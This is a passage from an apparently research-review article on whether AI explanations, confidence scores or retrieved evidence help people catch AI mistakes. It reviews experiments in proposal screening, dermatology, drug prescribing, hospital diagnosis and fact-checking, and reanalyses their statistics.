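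On one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. The players had already chosen nitrogen. The first agent's explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. Anyone who knew the atomic numbers, 5 and 9, could find the error. The team would have lost the point if it had chosen the answer with the higher confidence.

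When people and AI disagreed in the tournaments, choosing between their answers by confidence gave the right one 52.3% of the time, close to chance. A score of 93% from one agent did not mean the same as 93% from another. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, and players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when given them.

The researchers also tested which features of an explanation predicted that the AI was right, and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Players favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed a sound understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Only grounding in evidence was among the strongest predictors of both. This supports the verifiability account, because a player can look up a cited clue in the question, whereas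 fluent reasoning may be as hard to assess as the answer.

But the study was observational, so agents that cited clues well may have been better in other ways. Players also rarely relied on either form of help by itself. From the recordings, the researchers attributed 4.4% of revised answers to explanations, 2.2% to confidence scores, and more than half to agreement between AI agents. The tournaments show that confidence scores from different systems can be a poor guide, but they do not show how players would have done with explanations alone.

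### What the averages hide

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

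Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed these results. The researchers suggest that others could focus less on both and more on the type of task and how people and AI divide the work.

The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, people scored 81% on bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, and people with AI scored 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI scored 73%, and people with AI scored 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

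This qualifies any advice about displays, since even a clear explanation is of limited use to somebody who can't assess it. But the choice between explanations and confidence may still matter despite the null result, because an average over many tasks can be near zero when a display helps on some and hurts on others. The researchers suspected such interactions but had too few studies to detect them. Their analysis also measured overall performance, not how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a display can help people when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong, leaving the total almost unchanged.

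The same team has since published a much larger analysis of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code the studies, and the October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is similar. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

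The researchers describe the analysis behind that association as exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI was better at the task than they were. Explanations may therefore have raised accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more often, which is the objection Bansal and colleagues raised to earlier studies.

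## Screening real proposals with a bare recommendation or a reasoned one

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds ventures tackling social problems, tested whether a written rationale helps people judge an AI's advice or just makes them follow it. In 2024, 228 people screened applications to the programme's Global Health Equity Challenge. They worked either without AI, with a pass-or-fail verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with that verdict and GPT-4's reasons for it. When they saw the reasons, they were more likely to follow the AI's advice to reject a proposal, including when experts rated it highly.

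### Five questions in two and a half minutes

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how MIT Solve screens applications. Screeners ask whether the application is complete and intelligible, whether there is at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge, whether it relies on technology, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. They reject the application if the answer to any of these questions is no. They consider the first and last questions matters of opinion and the other three matters of fact.

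The researchers picked 48 of the challenge's 531 applications at random and prompted GPT-4 separately on each question, with past MIT Solve decisions as examples. GPT-4 wrote a rationale of around 200 words, then gave a percentage for how likely the application was to meet the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail. GPT-4 passed 20 applications and failed 28.

People who saw only the verdict could not tell a 74% from a 10%, since both appeared as a fail. The experiment compares a bare verdict with a reasoned one, so it can't show how a graded score would have performed. A graded score might not have helped much. Lane and colleagues caution that the percentages were not true probabilities and could change if GPT-4 ran again on the same application.

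The comparison between the two AI conditions is otherwise fair. The researchers hid the rationales in one condition, so people judged the same verdicts in both, unlike the students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study.

Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts, meaning MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates. The other 156 were community screeners, mostly business undergraduates. Each person worked in two of the three conditions, in random order. Together they made 3,002 decisions, about 21 per application in each condition. Everyone could read the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so even people in the "human-only" condition had some help from AI. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each decision.

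### How often people agreed with the AI

| | Alone | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI advised passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI advised rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The AI's verdict raised agreement by 19 points. Adding the rationale raised it by only two more, all on applications that the AI advised rejecting.

When GPT-4's objection to an application was a matter of opinion, people followed its advice 12 percentage points more often if they also saw a rationale. Lane and colleagues found no difference between the two AI conditions when GPT-4 advised passing an application or failed it on a factual question. The pattern was the same for experts and community screeners.

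This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help people only when they make an answer easier to verify. A screener can search an application for evidence of a prototype, but cannot look up whether the idea deserves an outside reviewer's time. A fluent argument may sway that second judgment more than anything else on the screen.

The figures in the table also imply that people working alone rejected roughly 31% of the applications, while GPT-4 rejected 58%. The AI therefore made a lenient group stricter. Whether that improved their decisions depends on which applications deserved to pass.

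### Measuring decisions against an expert panel

The first accounts of the experiment mostly reported how often screeners agreed with the AI. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 paper, called the narrative approach "particularly effective" and noted that screeners were more likely to follow it. By that standard, a rationale succeeds if it persuades people, even when the advice is wrong.

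Later versions compared people's decisions with an expert panel's ratings of the applications. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post about the latest version by the technology company Okoone.

The panel's judgment is a weaker standard than known truth, and a "wrong" rejection here means one that the panel disagreed with. No independent check shows whether the four experts misjudged a health venture. One unusual opinion on such a small panel can change whether a proposal counts as good, and experts may undervalue unconventional ideas. GPT-4 had also seen examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, which would have made it look more accurate if the panel shared the organisation's preferences.

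The main finding changed once this standard was in place. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that people made better decisions with either form of AI help than alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the paper's 2026 version found that bare recommendations improved decision quality and narrative explanations did not.

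Both versions describe the same experiment, so the change probably comes from the analysis. In *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast interview, co-author Charles Ayoubi describes checking whether experts had graded the proposals people passed higher than the ones they rejected. Okoone describes a count of correct decisions, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The two methods can give different results because rejecting an excellent proposal lowers the first measure more than rejecting a barely adequate one, while the second counts each as one error.

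Even if bare verdicts significantly improve on people working alone and reasoned verdicts do not, as in the newer headline, the difference between the two kinds of verdict may be small. The more stable finding is that rationales made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions beyond what the bare verdict achieved.

### Productive overrides

The researchers define a productive override as a person identifying a flawed AI recommendation and deciding against it. Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that people override.

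In the interview, Ayoubi says that when the AI advised rejecting a proposal that the experts rated highly, people who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, while those who also saw a rationale overrode it about 40% of the time.

These figures probably rest on very few proposals. Rationales raised agreement with wrong rejections by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, but raised agreement across all 28 rejections by only about five. Let w be the share of the 28 that were wrong, and suppose that rationales had no effect on how often people accepted the correct ones. Then

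40w = 5,

so w is one eighth, or three or four proposals. If rationales also made people accept more of the correct rejections, there were even fewer. With about 21 people judging each proposal in each condition, chance differences between screeners are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But one or two unusually convincing rationales could account for much of it, and another set of proposals might give a quite different result.

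The same figures suggest that people became worse at telling right rejections from wrong ones, not just readier to accept any rejection. In the signal detection model, if greater readiness alone had raised agreement with wrong rejections from 20% to 60%, it would also have raised agreement with correct ones by more than 25 points. The overall increase was too small for that. Under the same assumption as before, sensitivity (d′) for the AI's rejections falls from about 1.2 to below 0.2. This is a rough estimate from rounded numbers, but it suggests a more serious problem than general leniency towards the AI.

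### Why wrong rejections matter more at this stage

According to Okoone, rationales reduced wrong acceptances but substantially increased wrong rejections. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* notes that people also went along with the AI when it approved ideas that the experts considered weak. But in the 2024 figures, people agreed with 88% of the AI's approvals whether or not it gave a rationale, so the rationales do not seem to have made that problem worse.

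Outside judges can still reject a weak proposal that passes early screening, though it takes up their time, but nobody looks again at a good one that fails. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) makes this point about a national funding programme, where it compared a language model with TF-IDF, a much simpler method based on how distinctive an application's words are. The language model wrongly accepted slightly fewer proposals (96 against 115) but wrongly rejected far more (175 against 68). A display that makes people less likely to overrule an AI's rejections is a poor match for an AI that already leans towards rejection.

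MIT Solve's usual procedure offers some protection against wrong rejections, since two people screen each application separately and discuss it if they disagree. But if both reject a good proposal, it is dropped without discussion. In Ayoubi's figures, people wrongly rejected good proposals 20% of the time with bare verdicts and 60% of the time with rationales. If the two screeners' errors are independent, both will reject a good proposal 4% of the time with bare verdicts and 36% of the time with rationales. Two people who read the same persuasive rationale may also make the same mistake, which would weaken the protection even if each person erred less often.

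A push towards caution may be welcome in other settings. Okoone reports that the researchers name quality control, compliance screening and fraud detection as possible examples. Flagging more cases is useful there if somebody investigates them, but that person would still need rationales that help them recognise the false alarms.

### What might have stopped people checking

The researchers looked for an explanation in mouse activity on the screening website, which they recorded in every session except the one with MIT Solve staff. When GPT-4 failed an application on a factual question, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. Some of them may have used the rationale as a guide to what to check. But people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view. Clicks are also only a rough measure of attention,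 because a person can read a whole page carefully without clicking.

The 2025 paper attributes people's greater agreement with the AI to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the five criteria. But consistency is weak evidence that the advice is right, because one model wrote all five rationales from the same application, and a single misreading could affect all of them. A screener who treats them as five independent opinions makes an error called correlation neglect.

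The researchers did not randomly assign stronger and weaker rationales, so persuasiveness may have varied with other things, such as how obvious a proposal's flaws were. Other experiments have varied persuasiveness on purpose.

The 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, concludes that narratives suppress productive overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The time limit would have encouraged this substitution. Five rationales of 200 words each come to 1,000 words, which most people need about four minutes to read, but the timer allowed two and a half. Lane and colleagues found no difference in decision time between the conditions, so any time people spent on the rationales left less for the application. With half an hour per proposal, they might have read both and checked the rationales against the application.

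Okoone also reports an explanation for why the effect was concentrated on rejections. People tend to give negative information more weight than positive information, and rejecting a proposal avoids committing money to something that might fail. A written case against the proposal gives them a justification for rejecting it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not distinguish it from the simpler possibility that GPT-4 wrote more convincing criticism than praise.

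In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat*, co-author Léonard Boussioux says that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but still usually agreed with them, and that the AI did not make screening faster. Closer examination helps only if people override more of the wrong advice, and Boussioux does not give separate figures for how often experts did so.

According to Okoone, the researchers suggest testing displays that give reasons for and against a proposal, disclose the AI's uncertainty, or explicitly invite people to disagree. Giving both sides is similar to explaining every answer option, as in Cohen and colleagues' law-school study. The researchers also propose testing rationales later in the selection process, when evaluators have fewer proposals to review, more information about each, and stronger reasons to check what the AI wrote.

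## Doctors, students and lay people reading AI diagnoses

At MIT Solve, written rationales had the same effect on experts as on business undergraduates. An experiment on skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) suggests that expertise matters more in medicine. Written explanations made lay people follow an AI's diagnosis more often, including when it was wrong, while wrong diagnoses hardly affected the accuracy of primary care physicians. But the physicians' accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall. Two other experiments also suggest that medical knowledge protects people less than this contrast implies.

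### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) describes two tasks. In one, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. In the other, 153 physicians had to name up to three possible conditions from a photograph alone, with no list of options. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases.

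Participants saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms. One group saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The others saw the diagnosis with a heat map, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers prompted GPT-4V to explain it whether it was right or wrong.

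About half of the participants answered alone before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Among lay people who did so, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
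| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced the largest overall gain, but also the largest loss when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right about five photographs in six.

These figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′) if we assume that lay people working alone were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. On that assumption, with confidence only, they accepted about 78% of right diagnoses and 45% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.91. With written explanations, they accepted 83% and 51%, for a d′ of 0.92. The criterion (c) moved from −0.33 to −0.50. Heat maps and similar photographs also give a d′ of about 0.9. By this estimate, the form of explanation affected how readily lay people accepted a diagnosis, but not how well they told right ones from wrong ones.

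The evidence that text influenced people more than confidence alone did is moderate. The gap between the effects on right and wrong diagnoses was significantly larger with text than with confidence alone (p = 0.035), but neither the extra gain on right diagnoses nor the extra loss on wrong ones was significant separately.

Nearly all of the lay people's improvement with the AI's help came from raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, and that half point could be chance.

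### Why the text persuaded lay people

GPT-4V seldom invented features. More often, it cited real but ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can confirm this from the photograph but may not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. This complicates the idea that explanations help when people can verify them, because a person may be able to check every statement in an explanation but not the diagnosis.

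In Zewe (2026), *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu offers a similar account. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's explanation with their training. A non-expert may use the same explanation to form their first opinion, and so accept a plausible mistake without questioning it.

Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text explanations still improved lay people's accuracy more than heat maps or poorly matched photographs. When the AI was wrong, text explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

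Some of this effect may come from how the researchers prompted GPT-4V. They told it to be as brief as possible and to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. An explanation that also listed reasons for doubt might have persuaded fewer people.

Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred most to the AI were the least accurate without it. They defined deferential participants as those who gave a wrong answer every time the AI did. Deferential lay people had scored 65.8% on their own, and other lay people 72.5%. However, the definition produces part of this gap. Each lay person saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong, and a more skilled person is more likely to get at least one of them right, whatever their attitude to AI.

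### How many errors the physicians caught

Working alone, the physicians gave the correct condition as their first choice 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with confidence only, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with text. The differences between these forms of help were not significant, but only about 19 physicians per form had answered alone first, so the experiment could have detected only very large differences.

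When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four forms. The researchers interpret this as resilience, but the physicians' accuracy was already so low that a wrong diagnosis from the AI could hardly reduce it. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. If the physicians did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the others, they corrected only about one in nine of its errors. Lay people corrected about half, but they had only two answers to choose from and could have done as well by guessing.

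Another comparison in the same study is better evidence that expertise helps people catch errors, though the effect seems modest. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and adjusted the results for other differences between participants. The share who corrected none of the AI's errors was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

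Written explanations may also have helped physicians judge how reliable their own diagnoses were. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 when they worked alone. The improvement held even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist.

These physicians had already committed to an answer, which may also matter. When physicians saw the text first, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher. The difference was not significant in these small groups, and the order did not affect final accuracy overall. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

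### When gains and losses cancel out

The physicians' task made it hard to see how much a wrong explanation harms someone who would otherwise have been right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China, 15 questions each about which of five drugs to prescribe. The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the full question bank. The students had scored 61.7% on a preliminary test.

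Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, both before and after they saw the AI's advice. Each time, they earned

2 − Σ(pⱼ − xⱼ)² yuan,

where pⱼ is the probability a student gave to drug j, and xⱼ is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others. This rule rewards honesty. A student who is 70% sure of one drug and gives 30% to another can expect to earn 1.58 yuan by saying so, but only 1.40 by claiming to be certain.

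Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. The table shows the study's measure of accuracy, which is the average probability students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference (points) | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The average effect of explanations is then

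6.3a − 4.9(1 − a),

which is zero when a = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. At GPT-4o's actual accuracy, explanations raised students' accuracy by 3.3 points on average.

This calculation treats a point lost when the AI is wrong as equal to a point gained when it is right. At 73% accuracy, explanations add 4.6 points to the average when the AI is right and subtract 1.3 when it is wrong. They would do net harm only if a lost point mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a gained one. That could be true if the AI's mistakes were much more dangerous than the ones students make without explanations.

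The break-even accuracy varies widely with the reader and the display. The same formula gives the following figures for other comparisons.

| Effect of adding an explanation | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose first answer was right | 0.6 | 14.4 | 96% |
| Students whose first answer was wrong | 13.9 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Students shown one recommended drug | 6.6 | 3.1 | 32% |
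| Students shown two drugs with probabilities | 6.0 | 6.6 | 52% |
| Lay people in the skin study (text instead of confidence only) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |

The largest contrast is between students whose first answer was right and those whose first answer was wrong. Students who were already right gained almost nothing from an explanation of correct advice, and lost a great deal when the AI gave reasons for the wrong drug. They would benefit on average only if the AI were right in 96% of the cases where they were right themselves. This finding can't be built directly into a display, because nobody knows in advance which answers are right.

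These results suggest that the physicians in the skin study may have seemed resilient mostly because the task was so hard. They were usually wrong before they saw the AI's diagnosis, like the students who lost only 1.3 points.

Explanations may also do more harm to people who know more. In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues found that explanations lowered the scores of more competent students with appropriate doubts by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Less competent but overconfident students gained 9.9 points on average across all cases. These were all students, so the results may not apply to experienced doctors, who have more knowledge to draw on when challenging an explanation.

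### Trust that was already too high

Khanna and colleagues model an explanation as multiplying the weight a reader gives to the AI's recommendation by

exp(λq),

where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how much the reader is swayed by that. They assume that a language model's explanations seem equally good, on average, whether its answer is right or wrong. The same multiplier then strengthens both kinds of advice.

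The researchers also calculated how accurate students would have to think the AI was to change their answers as much as they did. When the AI was right and gave an explanation, this figure was 88%, about 15 points above its true accuracy of 73%. Without an explanation it was 84%, so most of the excess trust came from the recommendation itself, and explanations added about four points.

Some students saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with a probability for each, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, these students assigned 18.2% to the correct drug, compared with 10.4% for students who saw one recommendation. The researchers treat the two formats as equally informative, but the format with probabilities also showed a second drug, which may sometimes have been the correct one.

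When students saw probabilities, explanations reduced the figure from 18.2% to 11.6%, a loss of 6.6 points, compared with a loss of 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse. However, their standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.2 points on the 3.5-point difference between these losses, so it could easily be chance. The results show more clearly that probabilities did not protect students from a persuasive explanation.

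### Biased advice in hospital cases

Practising clinicians can also become much less accurate when given bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without.

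Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to HealthDay (2023), two of the cases came without AI predictions, to establish how accurate clinicians were alone. Others came with predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one. The explanations were image-based.

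Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate than their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. That gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. When clinicians saw the biased model's predictions, they were 11.3 points less accurate than their baseline, and adding explanations did not reduce this loss.

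These clinicians evidently could have judged correctly on their own, and their professional training did not keep the AI from misleading them. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, lead author Sarah Jabbour says that developers need better tools to communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. The failure may therefore be partly due to the particular explanations used. Clearer ones might have exposed the bias, although the medical students' results show that a clear explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

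### Text, heat maps and example photographs

In all three experiments, the explanations supported whatever the AI had recommended, and they did not clearly help people correct wrong advice in any of them. Lay people and medical students did worse with written explanations when the AI was wrong. The physicians in the skin study and the hospital clinicians were about as accurate with explanations as without them.

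Explanations can still help specialists overall. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions, was 2.8 points higher with an explained AI than with a standard one. This gain covers both right and wrong AI diagnoses, so it does not show whether the dermatologists caught more errors. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at more points in the image when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

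Only the skin study directly compared text, heat maps and example photographs. Among lay people, text had the strongest influence, followed by similar photographs, while heat maps had little more effect than showing the AI's confidence alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this to effort, since people have to interpret a heat map or compare photographs for themselves, while text gives them a complete explanation.

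One result fits this account. When the AI was wrong but dermatologists had rated its explanation highly, text reduced lay people's accuracy by 12 points more than a heat map did (p = 0.033). But this was one of many comparisons, and the difference was smaller and not significant for poorly rated explanations.

The researchers suggest similar photographs as a safer choice for the public because they encourage people to compare cases. The evidence for this is weak. When the AI was wrong, photographs did not differ significantly from text, and showing only the AI's confidence did less harm than either. The photographs also all had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so when it mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, people saw three similar melanomas and no harmless moles.

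## Ten ways to show a fact-checker what the AI found

In the skin study, everyone saw the AI's diagnosis. A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when people see the material an AI found but not its conclusion. The researchers showed different groups of people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. People's overall accuracy rose significantly only when they saw search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Even then, they caught hardly any more of the AI's mistakes than people working alone, and they improved mainly on sentences the AI had judged correctly.

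### How the AI checks a sentence

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web and selects relevant quotations. It then explains whether each claim is accurate, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. One example sentence calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. One quotation gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the vitamin C content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. The AI compares the two figures in its reasoning, which someone who sees only the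 quotations would have to do alone.

The system repeats the whole process 50 times for each sentence and discards badly formatted attempts, which leaves about 33 on average. Its final verdict is the majority verdict, and its confidence is the share of attempts that agree with that verdict. If 20 of 33 attempts call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 61%. The system was more often right when its confidence was higher.

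Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The researchers compared their displays on these 280 sentences.

### What each display did

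Ten separate groups of about 72 people judged sentences under different conditions. In the table, "better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from people without AI help. Every display with evidence also included the search results.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
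| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
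| Debate: one full output for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The two displays that combined reasoning with verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Overreliance was also statistically significant when people saw a verdict with a confidence score, but not when they saw a verdict alone. This is weak evidence that the score caused the harm, because the result with the score was only just significant (p = .042) and people who saw a verdict alone also did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong.

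No group saw confidence alone, so the experiment does not show whether a score would have done better or worse than evidence. These 280 sentences would also have been a poor test of a score, because the AI's confidence in them ranged only from 50% to 62%. People could learn little from the number except that the AI was unsure.

The debate display showed two complete outputs side by side, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. People may have ignored it. The result is weak evidence about debates with several rounds.

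### How many mistakes people caught

People without AI help were correct about 67.3% of the time, and people with search results and evidence were correct 73.3% of the time (p = .023). A caption in the paper lists the first figure as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts. The AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences and right on about 169, so the percentages correspond to the approximate counts below.

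| | No AI help | Search results and evidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors corrected (of 111) | 68 | 71 | 50 |
| AI's right answers rejected (of 169) | 49 | 35 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.60 |

People in the first two groups never saw the AI's verdict, so for them "corrected" means only that they were right where the AI was wrong. The 50 in the last column follows from that group's overall accuracy.

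Seeing evidence made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and barely changed how readily they agreed with it. But almost all of the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. Seeing reasoning and verdicts mostly made people readier to agree. They rejected even fewer right answers than people who saw evidence, but they also missed 18 errors that people without help would have caught.

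The results for showing evidence alone are promising but not conclusive. The researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, which made it more likely that one would reach p = .023 by chance. Evidence alone did significantly better than the debate display and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than any of the other six. The small gain on the AI's errors could also be due to chance, and the true effect could be a small loss.

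Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may often be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. But the quotations were not a neutral selection, because the system took them from an attempt that had reached the majority verdict. An AI that quotes one-sidedly could mislead people even without stating a conclusion.

The researchers also offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay reduced overreliance. Here, people without AI help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but the bonus did not reduce the harm from reasoning with verdicts. With the bonus, evidence no longer had a significant benefit.

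### Evidence in other fact-checking experiments

An earlier experiment found a similar contrast between evidence and explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims written to be hard to check. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw the verdict and explanation ChatGPT gave based on those paragraphs.

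| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not compared here |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1 minute |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with paragraphs (73%) as with explanations (74%), but d′ was about 0.9 with paragraphs and 0.7 with explanations. Paragraphs therefore protected people better against ChatGPT's errors, but took two and a half times as long to use. Showing both was no better than showing the paragraphs alone.

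Search results alone helped in this experiment, unlike in the DeepMind study. One likely reason is that DeepMind's raters could already search the web without the AI. The AI's contribution was to pick out a few relevant sentences. Each group in the earlier experiment also had only 16 people.

People read evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, its certainty, and two source documents that they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People opened every document 83% of the time without an explanation, but only 55% to 57% of the time with one.

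Even so, explanations did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's wrong verdicts. They used them 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. All three groups had a d′ of about 1. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people over-relied on reasoning and verdicts even with the quotations on the same screen, but the tasks were different. Warren and colleagues asked people whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which may have made them suspicious of it. Everyone also saw a verdict, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one.

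### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A confidence score can also help without anybody reading it. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. Cohen and colleagues calculated a similar rule for visual puzzles.

The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. If people are right on a share h of the rest, the accuracy of the whole system is

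accuracy ≈ 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × h.

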